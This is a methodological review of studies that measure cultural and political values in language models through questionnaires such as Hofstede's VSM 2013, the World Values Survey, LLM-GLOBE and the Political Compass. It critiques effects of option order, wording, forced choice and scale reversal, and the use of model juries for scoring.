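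The formulas don't correct for how much of the scale a model uses. Suppose one model answers the power distance questions with 5s and 1s, and another answers them with 4s and 2s. The first model's score could be 240 points above the constant C and the second's only 120, although both lean the same way on every question.

Direct comparisons with WVS answers lack this protection. If a model rates everything as fairly important, it will look closest to countries whose people do the same, and a researcher can easily mistake this for shared values. To check for this, researchers can add reversed versions of the questions and see whether the answers reverse too.

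### Answers the model would not have given

A person who finds none of the options suitable can leave the question blank, but researchers often don't let models do that. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that gave models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

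Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without this instruction. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The two Mistral models picked one most often, 76% and 71% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it presented arguments for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals. Many of these replies would have been useful to a reader, but the test has no way to record them.

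The wording of the instruction also affects whether a model gives a usable answer. The researchers tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with the threat that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no usable answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats began. Any comparison of these models would therefore have depended on which instruction the researchers chose.

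VSM 2013 is less extreme because all its questions have a middle option, such as "undecided" or "sometimes". But "undecided" doesn't mean "it depends on the company". Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found that GPT-4 often gave no usable number for VSM and WVS questions either.

A model may show a preference only when the answer scale has no middle option. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities more than others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked it to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it also preferred some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

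Khan and colleagues see this as a warning against treating forced choices as evidence of deep biases. That seems right, but the neutral answers aren't necessarily more truthful. A developer can easily train a model to say that all lives are equal, and the same model might still favour some people when it has to ration medicine. The better format depends on how the model will be used. If users will ask it to choose, a forced choice is informative, provided that the model's preference stays the same when the options are reordered.

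### Wording

Röttger and colleagues also tested ten ways of introducing each statement, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". They used the two models that had given the most usable answers and set the temperature to 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B on 14.

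The overall results moved by about three points on axes that run from −10 to 10, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. Still, both models stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Researchers can check for this effect by using several wordings and reporting the lowest and highest scores along with the average.

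### Format effects compared with differences between countries

Whether such shifts count as large depends on how much countries differ. Khan and colleagues measured both, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 WVS and Pew questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, had the models answer in words or with only a number. Neither change affects the meaning of the question.

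Answers run from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the answer format often shifted the answers by more than that. Steps on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a model's average answer would shift by about 0.114 if it moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

The researchers then tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposite styles for each of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models judged 100 pairs per dimension. The table shows how much four changes to the task affected the results, and asterisks mark effects significant at the 0.05 level. The two middle columns use a different measure from the outer two, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

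| Dimension | Comparing letters or rating each one | 4, 5 or 6 answer options | Role given to the model | With or without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
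| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Asking for reasons had some very large effects, while the number of answer options mattered little. Power distance hardly moved under any of the changes. Khan and colleagues call the change of role (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) trivial, but a hiring manager may reasonably want something different from a letter than an applicant does. It is also unclear how much the test reflects values, since one style may simply produce a worse application.

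They also tested whether a few dimensions can predict the rest, which they call extrapolability. The models answered VSM questions as people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by similar scores. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. This is a good reason not to call a model American based on its individualism score. But the same was true of the human data, so the result reflects Hofstede's dimensions more than the models. The test also gave each model a different set of 13 countries, which mixes differences between countries with differences between models.

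Khan and colleagues tested steerability, meaning whether prompts can make a model represent a given culture, by comparing how far the models' answers were from people's answers with how far the countries were from each other. With a cultural prompt from earlier research, the first distance was 6.14 times the second. With a prompt that software had optimised on half the questions, it was 1.94 times the second. They conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a culture than a model prompted to represent it.

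That conclusion may be too harsh for the optimised prompt. If 0.114 is the typical spread of country averages on a question, two countries differ by about 0.16. An individual might easily differ from their own country's average by 0.3, so a real citizen's answers would also have a ratio of about 2. Picking options at random would give a ratio of roughly 2.5, so the ratio of 6.14 is far worse than random. This suggests a systematic problem, such as the models or the researchers reading a scale backwards, and not just ignorance of the countries.

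Khan and colleagues conclude that stability, extrapolability and steerability don't hold in general, though each may hold in particular cases. They say explicitly that they are not claiming survey-based evaluation is fundamentally invalid. Their evidence is strongest on stability, especially from the tests that reversed the answer options and changed numbers to words.

### Scores that move and rankings that hold

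*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore et al., 2024) reports more consistency. Models' answers to value-laden questions were relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, related questions on the same topic, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. With some exceptions, the models were about as consistent as the human participants, although that comparison covered only paraphrases and related questions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, paraphrases and translations, which may have made them unusually uniform.

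This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results. A model's answers can favor the same side of most issues but vary a lot in how strongly they favor it, much as GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved within one quarter of the political chart.

*GYROval* examines this difference between scores and rankings. Didenko and colleagues gave 224 two-option scenarios, modelled on those of CDEval, to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scenarios measure two dimensions associated with the WVS. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to what the researchers call emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the secular or emancipative option.

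The models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when acting as an agent for a user. The share also varied by topic, from 55% for science to 76% for family. Each role and topic had its own scenarios, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios themselves rather than the role or topic.

The table shows how closely the models' rankings agreed across conditions, measured by average rank correlation. The tests of language and temperature covered only 11 of the models but used identical scenarios.

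| What changed | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| English or Russian | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All of these are better than chance, but 0.35 is weak evidence that a ranking is stable. The agreement comes mostly from the models at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both dimensions, whereas T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative dimension.

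A stable ranking justifies a claim like "Claude Sonnet 4.5 picks the emancipative option more often than GPT-5 in scenarios of this kind". It doesn't justify a claim about which country either model resembles, because that depends on the scores themselves, which moved by more than a fifth of the scale. It also gives little basis for comparing two models in the middle of the ranking.

A ranking can even be stable because of the order of the answer options. *GYROval* always presented its options in the same order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score high in every role, topic and language. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial order effects, but they no longer have its details, so its result is hard to assess.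 They plan to repeat part of the test with the options reversed.

### Questionnaires and free text

Even a consistent questionnaire result may not predict what a model will write. Li and colleagues found that Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a personality questionnaire, but 5 when language models rated its written responses to short scenarios.

*STONIC* tests this on a much larger scale with Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models filled in a 40-item questionnaire by Schwartz. They also responded to 5,144 situations in three ways: rating possible responses one at a time, choosing between two of them, and writing a short answer. Software then identified the values in the written answers.

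Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the ten values for each model twice, once from its questionnaire answers and once from its free text. Across 14 models, the two rankings had a median correlation of only 0.04, with a range from −0.18 to 0.46, so a typical model's questionnaire answers were practically useless for predicting which values its writing would express.

But the questionnaire and the free-text prompts also differ in content, since the questionnaire describes people and the prompts describe unrelated situations. When the situations were the same, the median correlations were much higher: 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.44 between ratings and free text. So the format matters considerably, especially when the model writes its own answer, but the correlation of 0.04 overstates its effect.

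In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave a different answer in each format. It gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between two responses, it consistently preferred another one. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan for regaining control. None of these answers is obviously wrong, and a person might well give all three.

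The software that scored the text adds more uncertainty. The researchers' main method ranked universalism, which includes concern for all people and for nature, ninth out of ten values, while another classifier ranked it among the top three for the same answers. The main method measures whether a text supports a value, whereas the other measures only whether the value is present.

The result is a reason to be cautious about Hofstede's questionnaire too, but the number doesn't apply to it. Schwartz's values can be ranked within one respondent, while Hofstede's scores compare countries, and *STONIC* includes no countries. It also tested only open-weight models, mostly quite small ones. Studies that test the same cultural values in both formats, such as *LLM-GLOBE* and the one by Kabir and colleagues, are more directly relevant.

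### Remedies and their cost

Asking each question twice, once with the options reversed, is usually enough for VSM 2013. Trying every order of five options would take 120 versions of each question, and most of them would scramble a scale that only makes sense in order. Averaging the answers to the two versions largely cancels a preference for the first or last option, but not one for the middle. Telling the model that the options are in random order doesn't work. When Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, the imbalance in its choices went up slightly.

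Using several wordings further multiplies the number of answers needed, but researchers can offset this by doing fewer repeat runs. Luther and Brown's fifty runs of 24 questions took 1,200 answers for each set of instructions. Five wordings in two orders with five runs each would take the same number and reveal much more about how wording and order affect the answers. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

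Treating the question, not the run, as the unit of analysis requires no extra computing, but it makes many results less impressive. In *GYROval*, a typical model gave 6,750 answers, which contained about as much information as 227 independent ones. Comparing English with Russian answer by answer gave 11 significant differences out of 22 after correction for multiple tests, while comparing scenario by scenario gave none. The problem is worse for VSM 2013, which has four questions per dimension, because no number of runs can show how the model would answer a fifth question about authority.

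Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test. This takes little effort, and it prevents researchers from trying several formats and reporting the one with the most striking result.

Letting the model refuse or qualify its answer is harder, because it leaves gaps in the data. Chetvergov and colleagues counted unusable answers as missing and could compare ratings with choices for only 17 of their 35 model versions. The gaps aren't random, since models avoid some topics more than others. A reasonable compromise is to ask first without forcing an answer, report how often the model gives one, and then force a choice in a separate run. The forced scores can still be useful, but readers should know if the model would normally decline to answer half the questions.

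## The same values asked in closed and open form

Two studies have asked the same models both closed-ended and open-ended questions about cultural values. Karinshak and colleagues (November 2024) used LLM-GLOBE, their adaptation of the GLOBE survey. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, used Hofstede's questionnaire and ten questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). Both teams concluded that open-ended questions measure a model's values better.

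Both studies showed that closed and open questions can give very different results. It is much less clear which results are more accurate, because both teams changed the content of the questions along with the format. Some of the closed ratings in LLM-GLOBE may also run in the wrong direction.

### Ratings and short explanations

Karinshak and colleagues compared four American models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with four Chinese ones (GLM-4, Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-14b). In the closed part, the models rated 75 items from GLOBE's questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 7. A sentence before each item gave the model a job, such as middle manager at a certain type of company. The jobs covered 163 combinations of industry and company type, each at three ranks from entry-level employee to executive. This produced 489 jobs and 36,675 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times.

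With so many answers, even tiny differences between models become statistically significant, as the researchers acknowledge. But the jobs don't add any questions about values, so each dimension still has only about eight items.

For the open part, the researchers wrote ten questions for each of GLOBE's nine dimensions, and GPT-4 wrote another 90 for each in the same style, making 900 in all. In one, a manager decides whether bonuses should depend on merit or be equal for everyone in the same role. In another, a professor can give a bonus point to each student who submits a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students submit one. The model has to explain its decision in fewer than 100 words. The open questions are therefore mostly a choice with a short explanation, closer to a two-option scenario than to ordinary conversation.

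The explanation can still include conditions and reasons that a rating can't. Qwen chose to reward the whole class if about 75% of the students took part, but otherwise to give the point only to those who had submitted the form. In a scenario where a new employee notices a problem in a senior leader's plan, both GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0 would raise it tactfully, and Ernie adds that its wording gives the leader "face". Both answers show similarly low power distance, but two similar ratings would not show Ernie's concern for the leader's face.

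A "jury" of four models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b) scored each answer from 1 to 7, using lists of traits of high-scoring and low-scoring societies. An answer that firmly backs merit pay would get a 7 for performance orientation, while one that leans towards merit pay but acknowledges the advantages of equal bonuses would get a 5.

To combine the four scores, the researchers had people rate 216 answers and fitted a regression to 144 of them. The result was this formula:

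score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude − 0.016 × Ernie + 0.014 × Qwen − 0.372 if the answer is in Chinese + a constant

On the other 72 answers, the formula's score differed from the human ratings by 0.64 points on average and accounted for 88% of their variation.

The next table shows the average results for both parts, next to the scores of people in the GLOBE survey.

| Dimension | US models, closed | US models, open | People, US | Chinese models, closed | Chinese models, open | People, China |
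|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 2.35 | 4.53 | 6.14 | 4.36 | 4.37 | 5.67 |
| Power distance | 3.41 | 2.45 | 2.85 | 4.70 | 2.53 | 3.10 |
| Institutional collectivism | 3.83 | 4.59 | 4.17 | 5.08 | 4.84 | 4.56 |
| In-group collectivism | 3.28 | 4.51 | 5.77 | 4.65 | 5.10 | 5.09 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 3.77 | 6.83 | 5.06 | 4.23 | 6.23 | 3.68 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 3.36 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.48 | 5.28 |
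| Assertiveness | 3.39 | 4.29 | 4.32 | 4.93 | 3.94 | 5.44 |
| Future orientation | 2.82 | 6.20 | 5.31 | 4.06 | 5.54 | 4.73 |
| Humane orientation | 2.97 | 6.29 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 5.27 | 5.32 |

Karinshak and colleagues distrust the closed results mainly because of scale-use bias. GLM-4 gave high ratings on everything, and on seven of the nine dimensions the Chinese models came in the same order: GLM-4, Ernie 4.0, Ernie 3.5, Qwen. One model is unlikely to hold nearly every value more strongly than another. In the open part, this pattern disappeared and the models' scores were much closer together. On uncertainty avoidance, for example, the Chinese models ranged from 2.75 to 6.47 in the closed part, but only from 4.41 to 4.52 in the open part. The researchers find the open results more plausible because the models' training texts probably overlap.

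This is a good argument against comparing different models' closed ratings, but a weaker one for the open scores, because models can agree for reasons that have little to do with culture. All eight models averaged above 6 on gender egalitarianism, probably because a question about whether to treat women equally has one obviously safe answer.

### Two jurors and a correction for Chinese

The jury was meant to balance American and Chinese judges, but the two Chinese models, Ernie and Qwen, have weights of practically zero, so GPT-4 and Claude determine the scores. When jurors mostly agree, a regression can give nearly all the weight to those that fit the human ratings slightly better, so the low weights don't show that Ernie and Qwen judged badly. Still, any meaningful Chinese perspective in the final scores comes from the human raters, some of whom spoke Chinese.

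In the study, GPT-4 wrote 90% of the open questions, answered them as one of the eight models, and had the largest weight on the jury. If GPT-4 associates collectivism with a particular kind of answer, that association could affect both the questions and the scores.

The accuracy figures don't show how well the formula works on the other 873 questions, because nearly every question in the test set must also have appeared in the training set. The 216 rated answers came from only 27 questions, with one answer per model to each question, and the researchers split them at random. The reported errors also imply that the human ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4 out of a possible 3, so most answers must have been clearly on one side or the other. A jury can account for most of that variation just by identifying which option the model picked.

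The correction for language most affects the comparison between the two countries. An answer that all four jurors rate 5 scores 0.372 points lower if it is in Chinese. Since only the Chinese models answered in Chinese, the correction lowers all their averages by the same amount. The table shows the difference between the American and Chinese models (American minus Chinese) with and without the correction.

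| Dimension | As published | Without the correction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.47 |
| Power distance | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Institutional collectivism | −0.26 | −0.63 | −0.39 |
| In-group collectivism | −0.59 | −0.96 | 0.68 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.38 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.01 | −0.39 | −1.28 |
| Assertiveness | 0.35 | −0.02 | −1.12 |
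| Future orientation | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Humane orientation | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Karinshak and colleagues found significant differences between American and Chinese models on every dimension except power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and they present power distance as an example of a shared value. Without the correction, the models would differ clearly on both of these dimensions, the difference in assertiveness would disappear, and the difference in performance orientation would change direction.

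The correction may still be right. The regression includes it because the human raters scored Chinese answers lower than the jurors' scores alone would predict. For example, GPT-4 might score a polite Chinese phrase about teamwork as strongly collectivist when a Chinese speaker would recognise it as a formality. GPT-4's score would then be too high, and it would be right to lower it.

The same correction is less likely to be right for all nine dimensions. A juror that overestimates collectivism in Chinese answers may well underestimate assertiveness. A separate correction for each dimension would need many more human ratings, since there were only 16 training answers per dimension on average. The size of the correction is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the formula's typical error and the 144 answers gives a 95% margin of about ±0.27 points, so the true correction could be anywhere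 between 0.1 and 0.64, but the published significance tests treat it as exact.

With or without the correction, the differences between the models match those between people only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2 across the nine dimensions. The Chinese models score as more loyal to family and group than the American ones, and the American models as more assertive, but both differences are reversed in the survey scores used here.

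### Ratings that may run backwards

The sample item from the closed part of LLM-GLOBE describes an organisation that stresses order and consistency even at the expense of innovation. Ratings run from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Agreement is a sign of high uncertainty avoidance but gets a low number, so a researcher has to reverse the rating by subtracting it from 8. *The GLOBE Project* page from the Hanges Lab at the University of Maryland offers GLOBE's questionnaires and the code for building the scales, but Karinshak and colleagues don't describe any reversal.

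The American models' scores on the closed questions look as if nobody reversed the scale. Taken literally, they mean that these models care little about performance (2.3), the future (2.8) or kindness (3.0). On the open questions, the same models scored 6.2 for future orientation and 6.3 for humane orientation. A change in question format could hardly cause such a large difference, but an unreversed scale easily would.

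Reversing the ratings brings the American models much closer to the human scores. The table shows the sum of the differences between the models' averages and the human scores over the nine dimensions.

| | Closed, as published | Closed, reversed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US models and Americans | 15.1 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Chinese models and Chinese people | 7.4 | 12.3 | 7.9 |

Reversing every rating is a crude test, because a rating of 1 isn't the high end on every GLOBE item. The GLOBE Project's *GLOBE Culture Dimensions, Definitions, and Scale Items* shows that 1 is always the high end for uncertainty avoidance, assertiveness, performance orientation and humane orientation, while the other dimensions include items where 1 is the low end. The list is only a guide to LLM-GLOBE's items, because it covers GLOBE's questions about societies and LLM-GLOBE's sample item is about an organisation.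 But the result is even clearer on those four dimensions, where reversal reduces the American models' total distance from 7.9 to 1.9 and raises the Chinese models' from 3.6 to 7.8.

It is unclear why reversal helps one group and hurts the other. The researchers may have processed the two sets differently, or the models may have used the scale differently. The Chinese models also differ from each other. Reversal reduces Qwen's distance from 13.2 to 8.5, much as it does for the American models, but raises GLM-4's from 11.4 to 25.1. GLM-4 may have used 7 for strong agreement, as many other questionnaires do, regardless of the prompt's instructions. In that case, no single correction would work for all eight models.

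None of this proves that the published ratings are reversed, since a smaller distance isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers may also have reversed the ratings without mentioning it. At least one sign in their results is wrong, because the t-value for the American models' power distance is negative although the models' average is higher than Americans'. The survey items are public, so anyone could settle the question by asking some of them again with the labels swapped.

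The Chinese models' published closed ratings are already slightly closer to the human scores than their open answers are, although Karinshak and colleagues argue that the closed results are too far from the human scores to be believable. If the American models' closed ratings need reversing, they too are closer to the human scores than those models' open answers, and closeness to the human scores would no longer be a reason to prefer open questions.

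### How things are and how they should be

The GLOBE Project's *Research Survey* (2006) covers each dimension twice, in one section on how things are in the respondent's society and another on how they should be. For example, the first section has a statement that the society stresses orderliness and consistency, and the second has a statement that it should. The two answers can be very different, since someone may report that employees in their country obey without question and wish that they didn't.

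LLM-GLOBE's sample item describes how things are, but the human scores seem to come from the questions about how things should be. China's score for power distance is 3.10, below the middle of the scale. According to the GLOBE Project's *Confucian Asia* page, the group of societies that includes China scores relatively high on power distance as people practise it, so China's low score makes more sense as a measure of how much power distance people think there should be.

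The closed part of LLM-GLOBE may have mixed questions about how things are with questions about how they should be. It has 75 items, almost the same as the 76 in GLOBE's list for societies, which has 38 of each kind. If the researchers averaged both kinds and compared the result with what people wish for, some of the differences are meaningless. For example, Karinshak and colleagues count power distance among the clearest mismatches, with the Chinese models' closed score (4.70) well above the human score (3.10). But a model that accurately describes hierarchical Chinese companies should score above people who say they want less hierarchy.

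It also means that the two parts of the study differ in more than format. In the open part, a model chooses what to do, whereas at least some of the closed items ask it to describe an organisation. A model could describe a firm as rigid and still recommend flexibility without contradicting itself. The choice of human scores also affects which models look typical of their country. The same GLOBE page reports relatively high in-group collectivism in practice for Confucian Asia, so the Chinese models' higher scores on that dimension might match how people there live and differ only from what they say they want.

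### From forced choice to free expression

Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on Bangladesh, Germany and the United States. Their prompts told the model to imagine being a married, highly educated, upper-middle-class man of 52 from Dhaka, Berlin or New York. So the study is about imitation, not about default answers. The researchers used English as well as Bengali and German, and put each question in four formats:

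- a forced choice between the survey's options
- the same choice with the options or the scale reversed
- an opinion on a statement, with the instruction to take a clear stance
- an opinion on the same statement, with an invitation to express itself freely

For example, GPT-4o, playing the man from Berlin, rated the importance of God 6 on a scale where 10 means "very important". When the scale was reversed so that 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale. When asked to take a clear stance in its own words, it said that spirituality could be personal but wasn't a universal necessity.

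GPT-4o then matched each free-text answer to one of the survey's options. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these matches and judged 95.7% correct. On another 100 answers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These are good results, but on the WVS answers, GPT-4o and the human raters disagreed mostly about God, abortion and homosexuality. Countries differ more on these questions than on most others, so even a small share of errors could affect a cultural comparison. A model judge that works well on one task may also not work well on another, as Bavaresco (2025) found when testing 11 models on 20 datasets with human ratings.

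For the WVS questions, the researchers gave partial credit for answers close to the country's. If people in a country typically answer 6 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 8, it is off by two of nine possible steps and scores 78%. Across the five models, the American role averaged 59% with a forced choice and 55% with the reversed forced choice, compared with 69% and 67% in the two open formats. For the German role in German, the scores rose from 63% with a forced choice to 79% with free expression, which is the study's best evidence for open questions.

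Other WVS results are less favourable. For the German role in English, forced choice scored 69% and free expression 72%, but answers with a clear stance scored only 60%. For Bangladesh in English, all four formats scored between 72% and 78%. The test has only ten questions, so moving one answer from one end of its scale to the other changes a model's score by ten points.

The Bengali WVS results in the September 2025 preprint are unusable. For all five models, three of the four Bengali columns repeat the English figures for Bangladesh, shifted by one column. For example, the Bengali results for the reversed choice are the English results for the normal choice. This is probably a copying error, and it affects one of the paper's main results, that the normal forced choice gave the best partial-credit score in only 13% of cases in the countries' own languages.

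### What the Hofstede results show

Kabir and colleagues also used all 24 scored questions from VSM 2013. For each role, they ranked the six dimensions by the model's scores and compared this ranking with the one from the country's published scores. The table gives the average rank correlation across the five models.

| Role and language | Forced choice | Reversed choice | Clear stance | Free expression |
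|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Germany, English | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Germany, German | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Bangladesh, English | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

The researchers report that an open format had the highest correlation in two thirds of the cases. That count includes the American results twice, once as English and once as the country's own language. Outside the United States, an open format had the highest positive correlation in 10 of 20 cases and a closed one in 8. In the other 2, all four correlations were negative. Two of the four formats are open, so an open one would have the highest correlation about half the time by chance.

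They also point out that all the statistically significant correlations came from open formats. Three of the 100 distinct correlations in these results are significant, each at 0.89. If all the orders were random, about three in 100 correlations, positive or negative, would reach the threshold.

The American results are more consistent, with all five models doing better in both open formats than with the normal forced choice. This is probably not just noise, although the models tend to answer alike, so their results aren't independent. The results are still hard to interpret because the order of the six dimensions depends on the unknown constants in Hofstede's formulas.

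Another possible explanation for the open-format results is that the models fell back on an American-looking default whatever their role. The published orders for the United States and Germany are almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a model that always gave the American order would do very well on the United States and score about zero on Germany, which is close to what the open formats produced. A default like this wouldn't explain the positive English results for Bangladesh, whose order is quite different from the American one. The researchers could check for a default by comparing each model's answers across its three roles.

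Kabir and colleagues made a second comparison that avoids the constants. For each dimension, they ranked the three countries by each model's scores and compared that ranking with the published one. The next table shows the averages over the five models.

| Dimension | Forced choice | Reversed choice | Clear stance | Free expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
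| Individualism | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Masculinity | −0.10 | −0.37 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.57 | 0.10 | −0.75 | −0.30 |
| Indulgence | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The normal forced choice did best on average across the dimensions. The open formats were much better on long-term orientation, somewhat better on individualism and power distance, and much worse on uncertainty avoidance.

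The researchers reached a different conclusion because they counted significant correlations instead of averaging. They marked a correlation as significant when a model put all three countries in the right order, but no ranking of three countries can be significant at the 0.05 level. The open formats produced the right order in 14 of 60 cases and the closed ones in 7. Guessing would produce it in about 10, or slightly fewer because the models' scores are sometimes tied. With so few countries, neither the researchers' count nor the averages can reliably show which format is better.

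### The question changed too

In VSM 2013, respondents say how important it is to have pleasant people to work with. In the open formats, the model gives its opinion of an extreme claim, for example that pleasant colleagues are "of utmost importance". Someone who considers them very important might reject the claim as exaggerated. GPT-4o then has to guess whether the right option is "very important", "of moderate importance" or something lower.

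Kabir and colleagues leave it unclear whether their statements concerned a nation's reputation or the respondent's own values. The illustration of their method shows the statement "For the Germans, having pleasant people to work with is of utmost importance," which is about a nation's reputation. The full list of statements omits the words "For the Germans." If the models received the version in the illustration, a better match with the published scores might only reflect stereotypes the models have learned.

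The statements also weaken the protection that Hofstede's formulas offer against a habit of choosing low or high numbers. In the open version, the first 14 statements alternate between "of utmost importance" and "of very little or no importance". Question 7, on being consulted by the boss, has the first wording, and question 2, on having a boss one can respect, has the second. A model that agreed with both statements would get a 1 on question 7 and a 5 on question 2.

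The formula for power distance multiplies the difference between these two answers by 35. So a model that agreed with every statement would score 140 points below the constant on power distance and, by the same reasoning, 160 points below it on long-term orientation. Its scores for individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance would equal the constant. Real models probably don't agree with everything, but even a mild tendency to do so would shift the scores on some dimensions and not others. Open answers therefore replace the habit of choosing certain numbers with a habit of agreeing.

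### Refusals as a sign of culture

Some free-text answers didn't fit any option. In the German role, this happened in about 5% of answers in both open formats. In the American role, it happened in 5% of answers in the clear-stance format and 7% in the free-expression format. It never happened in the Bangladeshi role. Most of these answers were about God and abortion. One response was that abortion should be left to the woman, "in consultation with her doctor and loved ones".

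Kabir and colleagues suggest that these non-answers accurately reflect German and American society, where people tend to value personal autonomy and see religion as a private matter. To test this, they added the Philippines, which is close to Bangladesh on a map of cultures based on the WVS. The Philippine role didn't produce any non-answers either. The researchers conclude that non-answers are typical of secular societies that value self-expression and that closed questions can't reveal them.

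The response about abortion does express a value, which many Americans would recognise as a clear position in favour of a woman's right to choose. It doesn't fit on a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", but that is a weakness of the scale, and counting the response as missing data discards the most informative part of the answer.

But the evidence that the non-answers reflect culture is weak. Most people in Bangladesh and the Philippines are religious, so the likely answer about God is obvious when a model plays someone from either country. Germans and Americans disagree much more among themselves about God and abortion, so the model's answers may be vague because no single answer clearly fits the role. Some of the unclassified responses were statements that an AI has no opinion, which shows that the model had dropped the role.

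A better test would compare the models with real people. Survey organisations record how many participants decline to answer a question or say they don't know. If Germans and Americans decline to answer questions about God and abortion more often than Bangladeshis and Filipinos, the models' failure to answer might reflect a real difference between these populations. Including countries that are secular but put less weight on self-expression would also help show which of the two characteristics matters.

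The Philippines also served as a test of whether the models answer open questions badly in languages with less training text. The researchers write that prompts in Filipino, like those in Bengali, gave negative correlations with Hofstede's scores, mostly in the open formats. But only 2 of the 16 Filipino correlations are negative, and one of them is −0.03. The Filipino averages for the four formats range from 0.18 to 0.29, so there is no clear difference between open and closed questions in that language.

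### Testing the format alone

To find out how the answer format affects the results, a researcher would have to keep the question the same, so that its wording couldn't explain any difference. For example, a model could answer "How important is it to you to have pleasant people to work with?" once by choosing from the five options and once in its own words. Someone who knows neither the country nor the model would then match the free text to an option. A third version could offer the options but ask for an explanation first.

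Neither study had people answer the open questions. Karinshak and colleagues compare a juror's score for a short text with the average rating that people gave on a survey scale, as if a 5 meant the same in both. They argue that any bias in how the jurors use the scale doesn't matter, since the same jurors score every model. That is true when comparing models that answer in the same language, but not when comparing models with people. The formula can also give scores above 7. Gemini's open answers on gender egalitarianism averaged 6.98 with a standard deviation of 0.75, which is possible only if some scores exceeded 7.

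The remedy is to give people the same questions and have the same jury score their answers without knowing who wrote them. The researchers wrote ten questions for each of the nine dimensions, and 90 short answers are too many for one person to write in one sitting. Each participant could instead answer one question per dimension, and a few hundred people per country would then provide dozens of answers to every question. Such a survey would cost far more than running the models, but it would show whether an American model's explanation of a bonus scheme is any more American than a Chinese model's.

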